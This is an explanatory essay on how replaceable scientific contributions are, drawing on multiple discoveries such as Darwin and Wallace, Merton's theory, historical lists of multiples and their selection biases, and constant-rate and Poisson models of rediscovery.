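# How replaceable are research contributions? Evidence from multiple discoveries and the loss of scientists

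## What it means for a research contribution to be replaceable

A research contribution is more replaceable the more likely it is that others would have made it without its author, and the sooner they would have done so. Sociologists and economists have gathered evidence on replaceability since at least the 1920s, mostly by looking for discoveries that two or more people made independently. Replaceability affects what a funder gains from a grant and which problems are worth a talented person's time.

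Any claim about replaceability depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened without a given person or result. *Everything You Need to Know About Historical Counterfactuals* (2023), a University of Turku explainer, gives the example that if Eddington had lost his faith in humanity, nobody would have observed how far gravity deflects light. Eddington kept his faith, so we can't check this claim against what happened. The same is true of claims about what would have happened if Darwin had died young.

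### Natural selection without Darwin

Charles Darwin wrote a sketch of his theory of natural selection in 1842 and expanded it in 1844, but published neither version. In 1858 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who was exploring in the Far East, sent him a manuscript containing the same theory. On 18 June Darwin wrote to the geologist Charles Lyell, "I never saw a more striking coincidence." He said Wallace could not have written a better short abstract of the 1842 sketch if he had owned a copy. On 25 June he told Lyell that his 1844 text already contained everything in Wallace's paper, at greater length. Wallace had known that Darwin was preparing a large work on species and varieties, but not what it would argue. As late as January 1858 he thought Darwin might reach a different conclusion.

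In *Darwin Deleted*, the historian Peter Bowler considers what the world would have lost without Darwin. In an extract, Popular Science's *What If Darwin Had Never Existed?* (2013), a wave sweeps the young Darwin off the deck of HMS Beagle in December 1832. The usual view is that very little would have changed without him, since Wallace had the theory too.

Prospect's *What if...Darwin had been lost overboard?* (2013) disputes this. Some historians doubt that Wallace's 1858 paper described selection among individuals rather than groups. The paper made little impression even when it appeared beside an extract from Darwin. Wallace stayed in the Far East until 1862 and could hardly have produced a big book much before 1870. Neither he nor anyone else besides Darwin had seen that the work of animal breeders could serve as a model for nature. On this account, natural selection would have had to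 wait until the eugenics movement drew attention to heredity later in the century. A review of Bowler's book in the magazine Distillations gives his date for this as the early twentieth century, and adds that if he is right, biologists today would understand evolution just as well.

These estimates range from no delay to about half a century, and much of the difference comes from treating separate questions as one. One question is whether anybody else would have found the result. Wallace did, and his manuscript is far better evidence of that than any historian's reconstruction is of the delay. Another is the lag, the time between a discovery and its independent rediscovery. Without Darwin, the public would have learned the basic idea of natural selection just as early, because his and Wallace's papers came out together. But a book that argued the case at length would have appeared at least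 a decade later than *On the Origin of Species*, which Darwin published in 1859.

Replaceability also depends on whether the replacement would have been as good. Darwin told Lyell that Wallace's paper would not reduce the value of his own book, because all the labour was in applying the theory. In a passage that a commenter quotes in the forum thread *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, Einstein judged special relativity "ripe for discovery in 1905", since Hendrik Lorentz already had the key equations and Henri Poincaré had taken them further. Einstein said his new contribution was seeing that the equations concerned space and time in general, and not just electromagnetism. Whether special relativity counts as replaceable may therefore depend on whether this interpretation is counted along with the equations.

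Sometimes a different result could have done the same job. Researchers curious about luminous jellyfish discovered green fluorescent protein, which biologists use to make chosen proteins glow under the microscope. A commenter in the same thread knew of no near-independent discovery of it. But once biologists wanted a visible marker, several laboratories tried the protein at about the same time. Without it, they might have searched jellyfish themselves or used the next best marker. The loss would have depended on how good that marker was.

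### Results, people and fields

Removing Darwin would take away not only his discovery of natural selection but also the book, the argument from breeders and whatever else he would have done. A person can therefore be hard to replace even if someone else could have produced any one of his results. One contributor to the thread makes this case for Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The contributor concedes that others might have published Shannon's two main discoveries about as early, but argues that he opened a field and largely finished it in one go, which usually takes five to ten people roughly five to twenty years.

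Removing a researcher also changes what other people work on. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group guide, explains replaceability with the example of a mathematical question. If you solve it, the answer arrives somewhat earlier, and whoever would have solved it later does something else, which another person might otherwise have done. The full effect of one researcher includes the work that all these displaced people do instead. Nobody has a good way to trace this chain, and most of the evidence does not account for it.

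A field depends less on any one scientist than its individual results do. In Prospect's counterfactual history, the Victorians still get a theory of evolution without Darwin, because the fossil record was already extensive and the philosopher Herbert Spencer was already promoting the idea. But instead of natural selection, they settle on the wrong mechanism, the inheritance of characteristics that an animal acquires during its life, until genetics makes it less plausible. One of the field's central results could therefore have been missing for decades while the field carried on.

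The effect of losing several scientists at once can't be found by adding up the effects of losing each one alone. *The Function of Prizes*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, discusses the mathematician Atle Selberg, who published an independently reached result ahead of a colleague and later won a Fields Medal. The post argues that if prizes exist to encourage discovery, neither man should get one for such a result, because progress would have been nearly the same without either of them. That is correct for each man separately, but without both, the result would have been missing until a third person found it. A study that removes one scientist at a time can therefore find nearly everyone replaceable, even in a field that would collapse if half of them left.

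### Discovery as a speed-up

If a result would have come anyway, its author's contribution is how much earlier it arrived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, suggests thinking of a discovery as an act that "moves the arrival of information" from a later time to an earlier one. Its value is then the value of having the information sooner, which can be much less than the value of the information itself. If a treatment saves 10,000 lives a year, a researcher who finds it three years before anyone else would have is responsible for saving 30,000 lives, not every life the treatment ever saves.

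Bostrom writes that if others would soon have solved a problem, solving it first probably did the world little good, however much skill it took. He illustrates this with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal shows the winner was capable of accomplishing something important and didn't. He makes an exception for solutions that people put to use at once. If a solution is useful only as a basis for more theory, having it slightly earlier has great value only if that further theory is both important and urgent. He also weighs the benefit of an earlier solution against what the same person could have produced by working on another problem.

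The passage annoyed some readers. In *2014 fields medals and nevanlinna prize anounced*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter replied that progress in mathematics expands what people are able to think, and another that mathematics feeds into almost every other science. Both may well be right, but getting an important result sooner can still be worth little, so these replies weaken Bostrom's argument only where other people build on the mathematics straight away. A third commenter made a stronger objection, accusing Bostrom of treating work on timeless questions and work on pressing ones as interchangeable. If a great geometer would make a mediocre safety researcher, the geometer gives up less by staying with geometry.

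The post *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* recommends that researchers who want to make a difference study discoveries that nobody else was close to making, rather than famous cases of simultaneous discovery. One reply disagrees, using a simple model in which science makes one important discovery a year, in a fixed order, and each is worth $1 billion a year. Somebody who makes the 2025 discovery in 2024 also brings every later one forward by a year, so the world is $1 billion a year better off for as long as the pattern holds. On these assumptions, even a modest speed-up can be worth a great deal. The weak assumption is that each discovery depends only on the one before it. If the next one also requires a new instrument, or data that takes ten years to collect, the year's gain disappears at that point.

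### The constant-rate model

The size of the speed-up depends on how likely others are to find the result if its author does not. The simplest model assumes that a missing result has the same probability *p* of being found each year, called the annual rediscovery probability. The result is still missing after one year with probability 1 − *p*, after two years with probability (1 − *p*)², and after *t* years with probability (1 − *p*)^*t*.

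The average wait, *W*, includes at least one year. With probability 1 − *p*, the search is then back where it started, with the same average wait ahead. So *W* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*W*, which gives *W* = 1/*p*.

If a missing result has a 3% chance of being rediscovered each year, it has a 74% chance of still being missing after ten years and a 54% chance after twenty. The chance of rediscovery reaches one half after about 23 years, but a minority of very long waits raises the average wait to about 33 years. At a 50% chance each year, the average wait is two years, and about 3% of results are still missing after five.

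| Annual rediscovery probability | Still missing after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 50 years |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 54% | 33 years |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 10 years |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 2 years |

The low rates in the table come from Matt Clancy's research review, *How common is independent discovery?* Based on several studies, he takes 2–3% as a plausible chance that someone else publishes the result of a scientist's project first. He then assumes that the scientist drops the idea and that the chance of someone else publishing it stays the same. If a project takes a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody has published the result twenty years later. If it takes two years, the same 2–3% covers twice the time, and the chance rises to 74–82%. For important work, Clancy tries 10% a year, which lowers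 the chance that the result is still unpublished after twenty years to 12%.

He notes that the rate in the calculation may not be constant, since it could rise as related knowledge accumulates or fall as researchers move on to other things. A second weakness he names is that ideas differ, since more people will be working on a problem that everyone can see is important.

Because of the second weakness, using an average rate makes a mixed collection of results look more replaceable than it is. If nine results have a rate of 2% a year and a tenth has a rate of 12%, the average is 3%, and the formula predicts that 54% will still be missing after twenty years. Calculating the two groups separately gives 61%, and the average wait rises from 33 years to about 46. The result with the high rate is likely to be rediscovered early, which leaves mostly results with the low rate.

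Darwin's sketch lay unpublished for 16 years before Wallace matched it, which allows a rough check on the model. If the chance of a match were 50% a year, the chance of going the first 15 years without one would have been about one in 33,000, so a rate that high looks wrong for the period as a whole. At 10% a year, the chance of a match within 16 years is 81%, and at 3% it is 39%. One case is not enough to choose between those two rates, and the rate may have been very different in 1858 from what it was in 1842.

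### Evidence in place of the counterfactual

Researchers cannot compare what happened with what would have happened without a contribution's author. Publication makes the problem harder because, as Clancy points out, the people best able to rediscover a result are also likely to hear about it, and they then have good reason to work on something else. A rival who was six months from the answer may leave no record of having been close. Researchers have therefore looked for situations that can serve as substitutes for this comparison, each of which has its own flaw.

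Duplicate discoveries are the most plentiful evidence of replaceability. If two teams reach the same result at nearly the same time, the result would have been found even without one of them, and the sociologist Robert Merton built a theory of science on how often this happens. But duplicates reveal only the rivals who published, and they are easy to miscount. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes a computational method that looks for them using numerical representations of papers. The researchers annotated 80 papers and classed 64 as simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of those, the same authors had spread their findings over several publications, so these cases don't show whether anyone else would have made the discovery. The other 34 were independent.

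Cases where communication was blocked come closer to an ideal experiment. Wars, secrecy and slow patent offices have kept results from people who might have found them independently, so a researcher can count how many of those results they did find. But separated groups also drift towards different problems, so one group may not find the other's result because nobody in it was interested.

Neglected results, like secret ones, can show how many years pass before someone else makes the same discovery. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance, hardly anyone took notice, and several scientists found them again decades later. The delay might have been much shorter for a result that people were eager to have.

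The remaining substitute is the loss of scientists through death or dismissal. Here somebody really is missing, as Darwin is in Bowler's story, and researchers can follow what happens to that person's colleagues and field. Such studies measure the output of the scientists left behind. They can't identify the papers the missing person would have written, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone else eventually wrote them.

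## Historical lists of multiple discoveries and their selection bias

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had apparently made independently. Sociologists call such a discovery a multiple (a doublet if it had two discoverers, a triplet if it had three), and one with only one known discoverer a singleton. Ogburn and Thomas took their cases from histories of the sciences and of practical invention, and accepted the historians' judgments of what counted as a new contribution. They tried to leave out cases where one person had done far more than the other. For example, they dropped the circulation of the blood because William Harvey's contribution seemed too different from Andrea Cesalpino's. They kept some doubtful cases, marked with a question mark or the words "claimed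 by".

About 60% of the cases are doublets, among them the telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both invented in 1876. The longest entry names nine claimants to the telescope. Ogburn and Thomas give a date for each discoverer in most of the doublets. The two dates are in the same year in about 40% of these cases and at least ten years apart in about a quarter.

These lags are a poor guide to how long a missing result would stay undiscovered. They leave out the longest waits, because a result that nobody has rediscovered has no second date. They also leave out rediscoveries that never happened because the first discovery was published.

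Later lists are longer. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, used 264 cases dating from 1600 to 1950. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton collected 1,434, dating from 1350 to 1990. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, call Simonton's collection the largest to date and say it took a decade of manual searching. The search was for multiples, so it found more cases of duplication but did not show how many discoveries had no duplicate.

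### Merton's argument

The theory behind the lists is that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that people had repeatedly rediscovered this theory too, including Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein.

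Merton's own claim was stronger. A University of Turku post, *Classics in Historiography of Science*, quotes his 1961 claim that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons. On this view, singletons rather than multiples need a special explanation, and often it is that one scientist published first and the others working towards the same result gave up.

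Merton supported this by pointing out that scientists keep early work secret and rush into print to claim priority. Among the motives reported by a sample of eminent American scientists, rivalry came second to curiosity. The historian John Hedley Brooke, writing in the London Review of Books, counts the argument from scientists' concern for priority among Merton's more plausible ones.

It is good evidence that scientists expect to have rivals, but much weaker evidence of how often a rival would have succeeded. If the first to publish gets nearly all the credit, even a one-in-ten chance of being beaten is reason enough to hurry.

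The words "in principle" also make the claim hard to test. Anyone can explain a singleton as a multiple that was cut short, so no number of singletons counts against the claim. Merton seems to have seen this difficulty, since he called his own hypothesis "apparently incorrigible" in a passage quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014). Testing it requires cases where the other scientists could not have heard about the first discovery, and the lists do not separate these cases from the rest.

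Merton thought that if a genius's discoveries had remained unknown, other people would eventually have made them, but that it would have taken many people to make them all. He therefore did not consider great scientists superfluous, and described the genius as "the functional equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists".

Suppose a scientist makes 20 discoveries, and 20 other people would each have made a different one of them three years later. Losing the scientist would delay each discovery by only three years, but it would delay all 20, whereas losing any one of the other people would delay at most one.

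Merton's evidence for this was partly the large number of multiples involving great scientists. That number would be high even if their discoveries were no more replaceable than anyone else's, because great scientists made more discoveries and historians have read their papers more closely.

### Failed attempts and duplicated effort

Merton wrote in 1963 that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that are "still poorly identified", a warning that people who cite him for the inevitability of science tend to leave out. Historians know who solved a problem but usually don't know how many others worked on it and failed. Nobody could therefore say how many scientists must work on a problem, and how able they must be, before a solution within a given time becomes likely.

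A hypothetical example shows why the failures matter. Suppose twenty teams work separately on a problem, and each has a 5% chance of solving it within ten years. The chance that at least two succeed is 26%. If two do, a historian who sees only those two may call the discovery inevitable, even though there was a 36% chance that every team would fail.

Merton wrote when research funders worried about "wasteful duplication", and he thought that cutting it could be self-defeating. In the invented case, reducing the number of funded teams from twenty to five lowers the chance of any solution from 64% to 23%, and reducing it to one lowers the chance to 5%. Merton accepted that duplication may be wasteful on routine problems, which are bound to be solved once somebody competent works on them seriously. He defended duplicated work on basic problems, where success is uncertain and much further research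 depends on the answer.

Merton also thought that making a discovery twice can be useful. A published result may go unnoticed, and a second announcement gives other scientists another chance to see it. The second discovery also helps to confirm the first, though Merton conceded that scientists have sometimes arrived at the same error independently. He wanted to find the level of duplication at which one more attempt would no longer appreciably raise the chance of success. He admitted that he had barely formulated this problem, let alone solved it.

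In the example, the twenty-first team raises the chance of a solution by 1.8 percentage points. To judge whether that is worthwhile, a funder would also need to know what the team could have done on another problem, which a list of multiples doesn't show.

### The missing denominator

A duplication rate is the number of duplicated discoveries divided by the number of all discoveries, and the lists supply only the numerator. Merton's list of 264 multiples would look the same whether they came from 528 discoveries, a rate of 50%, or from 26,400, a rate of 1%. As Clancy points out, such lists show that several people can have the same idea, but they do not survey all ideas.

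A longer list of multiple discoveries does not by itself show what share of all discoveries are multiple. Simonton's 1,434 cases would be half of 2,868 discoveries but 1% of 143,400. To learn this share, he would have had to list discoveries without regard to duplication and then check each one for a second discoverer.

Li and colleagues searched for multiple discoveries using citation data instead of hand-made lists. They took 12,564 papers that had at least 100 citations each and scored highly on a measure of how far a paper displaces the work it builds on. They grouped papers that had displaced the same earlier work and treated the papers in each group as multiple discoveries. They concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. Their search is much larger and more systematic than Merton's, but papers that displace the same work need not contain the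 same discovery. Even when they do, the match shows only that one of the authors was dispensable, given the earlier work.

### Which discoveries reach a list

Famous discoveries are more likely to appear on these lists. Ogburn and Thomas worked from histories of science, which cover the discoveries that historians thought worth describing. Historians have also searched far more thoroughly for rivals to Newton and Darwin than for rivals to a scientist who wrote a minor paper. The invented numbers below show how strong the effect can be.

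| Kind of discovery | Number made | Number duplicated | Duplicates on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 180 |
| Ordinary | 100,000 | 2,000 (2%) | 84 |
| All | 101,000 | 2,200 (2.2%) | 264 |

Here the historians list nine in ten of the famous duplicate discoveries and about one in 24 of the ordinary ones. Famous discoveries make up about 1% of all discoveries but 68% of the list. A reader of the list may conclude that duplication is normal in science, when 2.2% of discoveries are duplicated.

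The lists are biased even as a sample of famous discoveries. In the table, 800 of the 1,000 famous discoveries had no duplicate, and none of them is on the list. A defender of the lists could fairly argue for studying famous discoveries separately, on the grounds that their replaceability matters most, but that study would need to include those 800.

Lost singletons are missing from the histories, because historians will probably never hear of a discovery that one person made, nobody noticed and nobody made again. Such results would be the best evidence against Merton. One theorem about permutation groups was nearly lost in this way. Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott proved it independently in 1979, and mathematicians then used it widely. Whitty reports that, according to the mathematician Peter Cameron, most of it was already in a book that Camille Jordan published in 1870. If O'Nan and Scott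 had not proved it again, mathematicians would have had little reason to look for it in Jordan's book. Merton's example of Henry Cavendish, whose unpublished results other people later rediscovered, has the same weakness, because the best-known cases are those that were rediscovered.

Cameron suggests that Jordan's theorem was neglected because it was of little use until mathematicians had a classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Perhaps most lost results are ones that nobody needed, in which case we can learn little from their loss about results that many people want. But mathematicians did need Jordan's theorem a century later.

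Unpublished duplicates bias the count in the opposite direction. Kuratowski's theorem describes which networks can be drawn on a flat surface without lines crossing. As Whitty recounts, the Americans Orrin Frink and Paul Althaus Smith found it too, but cut their account to a one-line abstract. Lev Pontryagin and his teacher in Moscow also knew the theorem, as did Karl Menger in Vienna. A historian will record a singleton if they count only full papers, a doublet if they add the abstract, and a quadruplet if they also include Moscow and Vienna.

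This undercount could be very large. Suppose that for 60 of every 100 discoveries, someone else was within a year of the same result, and that 58 of these 60 people dropped the work when they heard the news. The published record would show a duplication rate of 2%, although 60% of the discoveries would have been made within a year without the scientists credited with them. Better communication widens this gap. Garfield (2004), in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton*, recalls that a stated goal of his Science Citation Index was to prevent or identify unwitting duplication. If the index prevents duplication, it lowers the number of multiples without making any scientist harder to replace.

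Coordination can have the same effect. In 1998 Tom Fowler proved a conjecture about colouring networks, using methods that only a small group of mathematicians had mastered. Whitty thinks a simultaneous proof was very unlikely, because the members of this group coordinated their work. If colleagues agree on who will attempt each problem, they produce no duplicates, even when another of them could have solved it.

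### Claims of independence

Lists of multiple discoveries count some as independent even though one discoverer knew of another's work. Ogburn and Thomas include Galileo among the claimants to the telescope, but by his own account he built his after hearing of a Dutch one. They also list both Archimedes and Simon Stevin as discoverers of the principle of hydrostatics, although Stevin had studied Archimedes.

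Li and colleagues say that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling discovered the double-helix structure of DNA independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, and that science would still have advanced if Franklin's framework had prevailed. But Watson and Crick used Franklin's X-ray data and might have taken longer without her, so the case is poor evidence that each pair could have made the discovery without the other.

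Information can also spread without anyone passing on a particular result. Francis Galton, in *English Men of Science* (1874), thought few discoveries were due wholly to one man. He described vague ideas that "float in conversation and literature" until somebody quicker than the rest sees what they amount to. Two people who draw on the same conversations may well publish the same discovery at the same time. Removing either would then change little, but removing someone who started those conversations might delay both people's work.

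Mathematics has clear examples of this, because a proof shows which earlier results it needs. Around 2003, three independent proofs showed that Moufang loops, a kind of algebraic structure, share a basic property of groups. Whitty notes that all three depended on a 70-page classification that Peter Kleidman published in 1987. These proofs are strong evidence that none of the three was indispensable, but they are not evidence about whether anyone else would have produced Kleidman's classification.

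Shared background does not explain every case. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that arises in formulas for sums of powers, appeared in posthumous books by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. Historians who looked for contact between the two mathematical cultures concluded that the discoveries were independent, and that the numbers are too specific to have followed inevitably from a general trend. One such case is better evidence for Merton than a dozen doublets among colleagues, such as Leonard Dickson and Joseph Wedderburn, who proved the same theorem in algebra while at the same institution and in close contact.

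### When two discoveries count as the same

Counting multiples also requires deciding whether two people discovered the same thing. Ogburn and Thomas credit the conservation of energy to five people, all in the 1840s. The historian Thomas Kuhn studied this episode and denied that it was a simultaneous discovery. In a passage that Whitty quotes, Kuhn describes the "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the experimental and conceptual elements from which others soon put the theory together. If he is right, each of the five supplied something different, and the loss of one might have left a gap that the other four did not fill.

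Whitty's answer is to compare smaller units. In mathematics these can be individual theorems, which have more definite contents than a principle such as the conservation of energy. This helps, but it does not settle every case. In 1954 Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson reported a theorem about the greatest flow a network can carry, and in 1956 Anton Kotzig independently proved a restricted version. A historian still has to decide whether the restricted version counts as the same discovery. Whitty also warns against separating a theorem from the body of theory it belongs to.

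The economist Jacob Schmookler criticised the broad labels in lists of inventions. Ogburn and Thomas name five claimants to "the steamboat", a label that covers vessels that differed in design and in how well they worked. Their entry for the flying machine names both the Wright brothers and Samuel Langley, whose successful aircraft carried no pilot. Labels this broad can turn almost any invention into a multiple, while narrow enough labels would leave almost none, since no two inventors build exactly the same machine.

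The best reply to Schmookler is that the right label for an invention depends on the purpose. A patent examiner needs to know whether two engines work the same way, but a passenger who wants to travel upriver needs only a boat that can make the trip. For the passenger, a rival's different design is a good replacement if it works about as well at about the same price, which nobody can tell from a list of names and dates.

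In 1983 the economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter test, which credits someone with a discovery only if it was part of the central message of their work and not a remark made in passing. He used the test to argue that other economists of the 1930s had not independently discovered the theory in John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory*. It would also exclude Patrick Matthew, who described natural selection in 1831 in an appendix to a book on timber for warships. Hardly anyone noticed the description until Matthew drew attention to it after Darwin published.

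Patinkin's test may be too strict, since a later reader can sometimes develop a passing remark into a full theory. But it is usually more useful for judging replaceability. Matthew had the idea of natural selection 27 years before Darwin and Wallace published, yet this had little effect on biology.

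## Chance models of duplication and the effect of field size

A list of multiples leaves out singletons and problems that nobody solved, but a chance model can provide estimates of how many of each to expect. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed one in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, nobody reaches for 368 of the apples, one man reaches for each of another 368, and two or more men reach for each of the remaining 264. This overlap occurs even though nobody copies anybody else and all the apples are equally easy to reach.

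### The Poisson model

Suppose *n* researchers might find a certain result over some period, and each has a small chance *q* of finding it, whatever the others do. The expected number of finders is *nq*, usually written λ (lambda). The chance that all *n* researchers miss it is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−λ) when *q* is small (e is about 2.718). The chance that exactly one finds it is *nq*(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1), or about λe^(−λ). In general, the chance of exactly *k* finders is about λ^*k* e^(−λ)/*k*!, where *k*! means 1 × 2 × ... × *k*. This formula is the Poisson distribution.

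When λ is 1, as it is for the apples, 37% of results have no finder, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. The approximation works well even for modest numbers of researchers. With 100 researchers who each have a 1% chance of finding a given result, the exact figures round to the same percentages.

In *Abstracts 1-199*, a set of summaries of his own publications, Simonton reports that in 1978 he tested Price's suggestion on Merton's list and on Ogburn and Thomas's. The Poisson model accounted for almost all the variation in how many multiples had two, three or more discoverers. In 1979 he used 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to compare chance with two other explanations, the spirit of the times and individual genius. Chance did best, followed by the spirit of the times.

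In 1986 he estimated that more than a third of possible discoveries are never made, which means that λ is below about 1.1 in the Poisson model. If so, the multiples that Merton took as a sign of inevitability come from a process that often produces no discovery.

### The chance that nobody else finds it

Suppose one researcher has found a result. Each of the other *n* − 1 researchers had a chance *q* of finding it too, so the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1), again about e^(−λ). The chance of a backup, meaning at least one other person who would have found the result in the same period, is therefore about 1 − e^(−λ). When λ is 1, the chance of a backup is about 63%.

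The share of researchers who duplicate someone else's discovery is higher than the share of discoveries with more than one discoverer. The thousand blindfolded men take hold of 632 apples, and 264 of these, or 42%, have more than one hand on them. Only 368 men have an apple to themselves, so 63% of the men are sharing. Researchers who count how many of their own finds somebody else also made will therefore report more duplication than a historian who counts each discovery once.

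If a field doubles in size and works on the same problems, λ doubles. What this does to replaceability depends on where λ started.

| λ before doubling | Finder has no backup, before | After | Somebody solves the problem, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 97% | 94% | 3% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 55% | 26% | 45% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.2% | 95% | 99.8% |

When λ is 0.03, doubling the field almost doubles the number of problems solved, and nearly everyone who solves a problem is still the only one to do so. When λ is 3, the added researchers mostly repeat what others would have done. Doubling has the largest effect when λ is about 0.7, where it raises the chance that a problem is solved from 50% to 75%.

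These figures assume that the number of problems stays fixed as researchers join the field. If the number of problems doubles along with the number of researchers, each problem gets as much attention as before and λ stays the same. The size of a field is therefore a poor guide to how replaceable its members' contributions are. λ can be lower in a field of thousands spread over enough specialties than in a field of thirty who all want to prove the same theorem.

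λ also depends on how long the search lasts. With an annual rediscovery probability of 3%, it is about 0.03 over one year, 0.3 over ten years and 3 over a century. The same finder may have almost no chance of a backup within a year and a 95% chance of one within a hundred.

### Estimating λ from multiples alone

The model lets us estimate λ from a list with no singletons. The probability of a doublet is λ²e^(−λ)/2 and that of a triplet is λ³e^(−λ)/6. Dividing the second by the first gives λ/3, so λ is three times the ratio of triplets to doublets.

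If a list has 180 doublets and 60 triplets, the estimate of λ is 1. The model then implies about 360 singletons and another 360 results that nobody found, neither of which the historians could see.

This method works only if the list is equally likely to include doublets and triplets. Simonton suspected that many multiples are missing from the historical lists, especially those with few discoverers. If historians recorded all 60 triplets but only 90 of the 180 doublets, the estimate of λ would rise from 1 to 2, and the estimated chance of a backup from 63% to 86%.

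### When λ varies between problems

A more serious difficulty is that the formula assumes the same λ for every problem. Suppose that λ is 0.02 for 95% of a science's problems, because hardly anyone is working on them, and 2 for the other 5%. The average λ is 0.119, which implies an 11% chance that someone else would also have made a given discovery. The true chance is 2% for the problems that few people work on and 86% for the rest.

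| Number of finders | Quiet problems (λ = 0.02) | Crowded problems (λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93,119 | 677 |
| One | 1,862 | 1,353 |
| Two | 19 | 1,353 |
| Three | 0 | 902 |
| Four or more | 0 | 714 |

A historian who collected every multiple in this science would have 1,372 doublets and 902 triplets, and would estimate λ at 1.97. That estimate implies that about 14% of problems go unsolved, but the true figure is 94%. Almost all the multiples come from the crowded problems, so the list contains almost no information about the quiet ones.

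Most researchers who find something would be misled in the same direction. Crowded problems are 5% of the total but account for 84% of the finds, counting each finder separately. A finder picked at random has a 73% chance of having a backup, and may reasonably conclude that duplication is common in science.

Simonton's good fits do not rule out a mixture of this kind, since the multiples in the example follow a Poisson distribution with λ = 2 almost perfectly. He encountered this problem in 1986, when he simulated six models of discovery. The models differed in, among other things, whether researchers heard of each other's successes and failures and whether the chance of success varied. They all gave the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of discoveries that were never made. His estimate that more than a third of discoveries are never made is therefore much less certain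 than the fit it is based on.

Another dispute from those years has a similar difficulty. The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner argued that communication reduces the number of multiples, because news of one discovery makes a second less likely. Simonton replied that one discovery seemed to make another slightly more likely in his own data, in Merton's, and in Ogburn and Thomas's. But variation in λ produces the same pattern even if no discovery affects any other, because a problem with two finders is probably one that many researchers were working on, which makes a third finder more likely.

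Estimates of λ differ widely. About 60% of Ogburn and Thomas's multiples are doublets, which implies a λ of about 1.4. Clancy describes a near-census of structural biology in which more than one team independently discovered 2.9% of proteins, which implies a λ of about 0.06. Some of this difference may be real, since protein structures are a special kind of discovery and science has changed since 1922. But if Ogburn and Thomas's list draws mainly on crowded problems, it would give a higher λ than a near-census even without those differences.

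### The long tail

Li and colleagues tested the Poisson model on four sets of multiple discoveries: Merton's 264, Simonton's 1,434, 880 from the Protein Data Bank for 1999–2017, and 624 that they identified in papers from 1900 to 2020. In all four, cases with many discoverers are more common than the Poisson model predicts, and a power law fits better.

The Poisson model and a power law differ most for big multiples. In a Poisson model with λ = 1, quadruplets are one twelfth as common as doublets, but octuplets are only 1/1,680 as common as quadruplets. Under a power law with the same ratio of quadruplets to doublets, octuplets would also be one twelfth as common as quadruplets, because each doubling of the number of discoverers reduces the number of cases by the same factor.

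Simonton's earlier success with Merton's data is compatible with this, since a model can account for most of the variation by predicting the numbers of doublets and triplets correctly. The model fails on the largest multiples, as Ogburn and Thomas's list shows. With a λ of 1.4, a list of 148 multiples has less than a 1% chance of including a case with nine or more discoverers, but theirs includes one, the telescope.

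Li and colleagues accept that the long tail counts against Merton's mathematics, but maintain that it supports his main claim of inevitability. This does not follow, since a tail that is long because λ varies means that more problems go unsolved than the average λ would suggest. In the mixed example, the average λ of 0.119 implies that 89% of problems go unsolved, but the true figure is 94%. Extra researchers on a crowded problem add little to its chance of being solved, so they can't make up for the lack of researchers on other problems. A long tail of this kind is evidence that researchers crowd onto some problems and leave others alone.

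The tail could also be long because the discoverers influenced one another, which would make the multiples weaker evidence of replaceability. Li and colleagues state in the heading of their chart of the four distributions that multiple discoveries "are not independent".

Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020) checked for this in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, using citations and co-authorship to look for links between papers that introduced an innovation at the same time. They judged 19 of 22 such papers to be independent. The sample is small and covers only one field over five years, but they based their judgment on more than a shared reference.

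For their own 624 cases, Li and colleagues used the disruption index to measure how far a paper displaces earlier work. To calculate it, they take the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, subtract the number that cite both, and divide the result by the number that cite the paper, its references or both. A score near 1 means that later researchers cite the paper but not the work it built on. They set a cutoff of 0.2 and used a language model to identify multiple breakthroughs among the papers above it.

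They argue that papers which displace the same reference are functionally equivalent. Their statistical evidence is that a high-scoring paper shares a field label with its most-cited reference 62% of the time, against about 1.5% for papers with random labels. But the labels are as broad as "Molecular Biology", and researchers mostly cite work in their own field anyway. The test also compares a paper with its reference, while the claim is about two papers that displace the same reference.

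One of their own examples shows how different such papers could be. Edward Lorenz's 1963 paper on deterministic but unpredictable flow, a founding work of chaos theory, displaced Lord Rayleigh's 1916 paper on convection currents. Another paper could displace Rayleigh's by giving a better account of heated fluids, without containing anything about chaos. By this reasoning, that paper would still count as equivalent to Lorenz's, although it could not have replaced Lorenz's.

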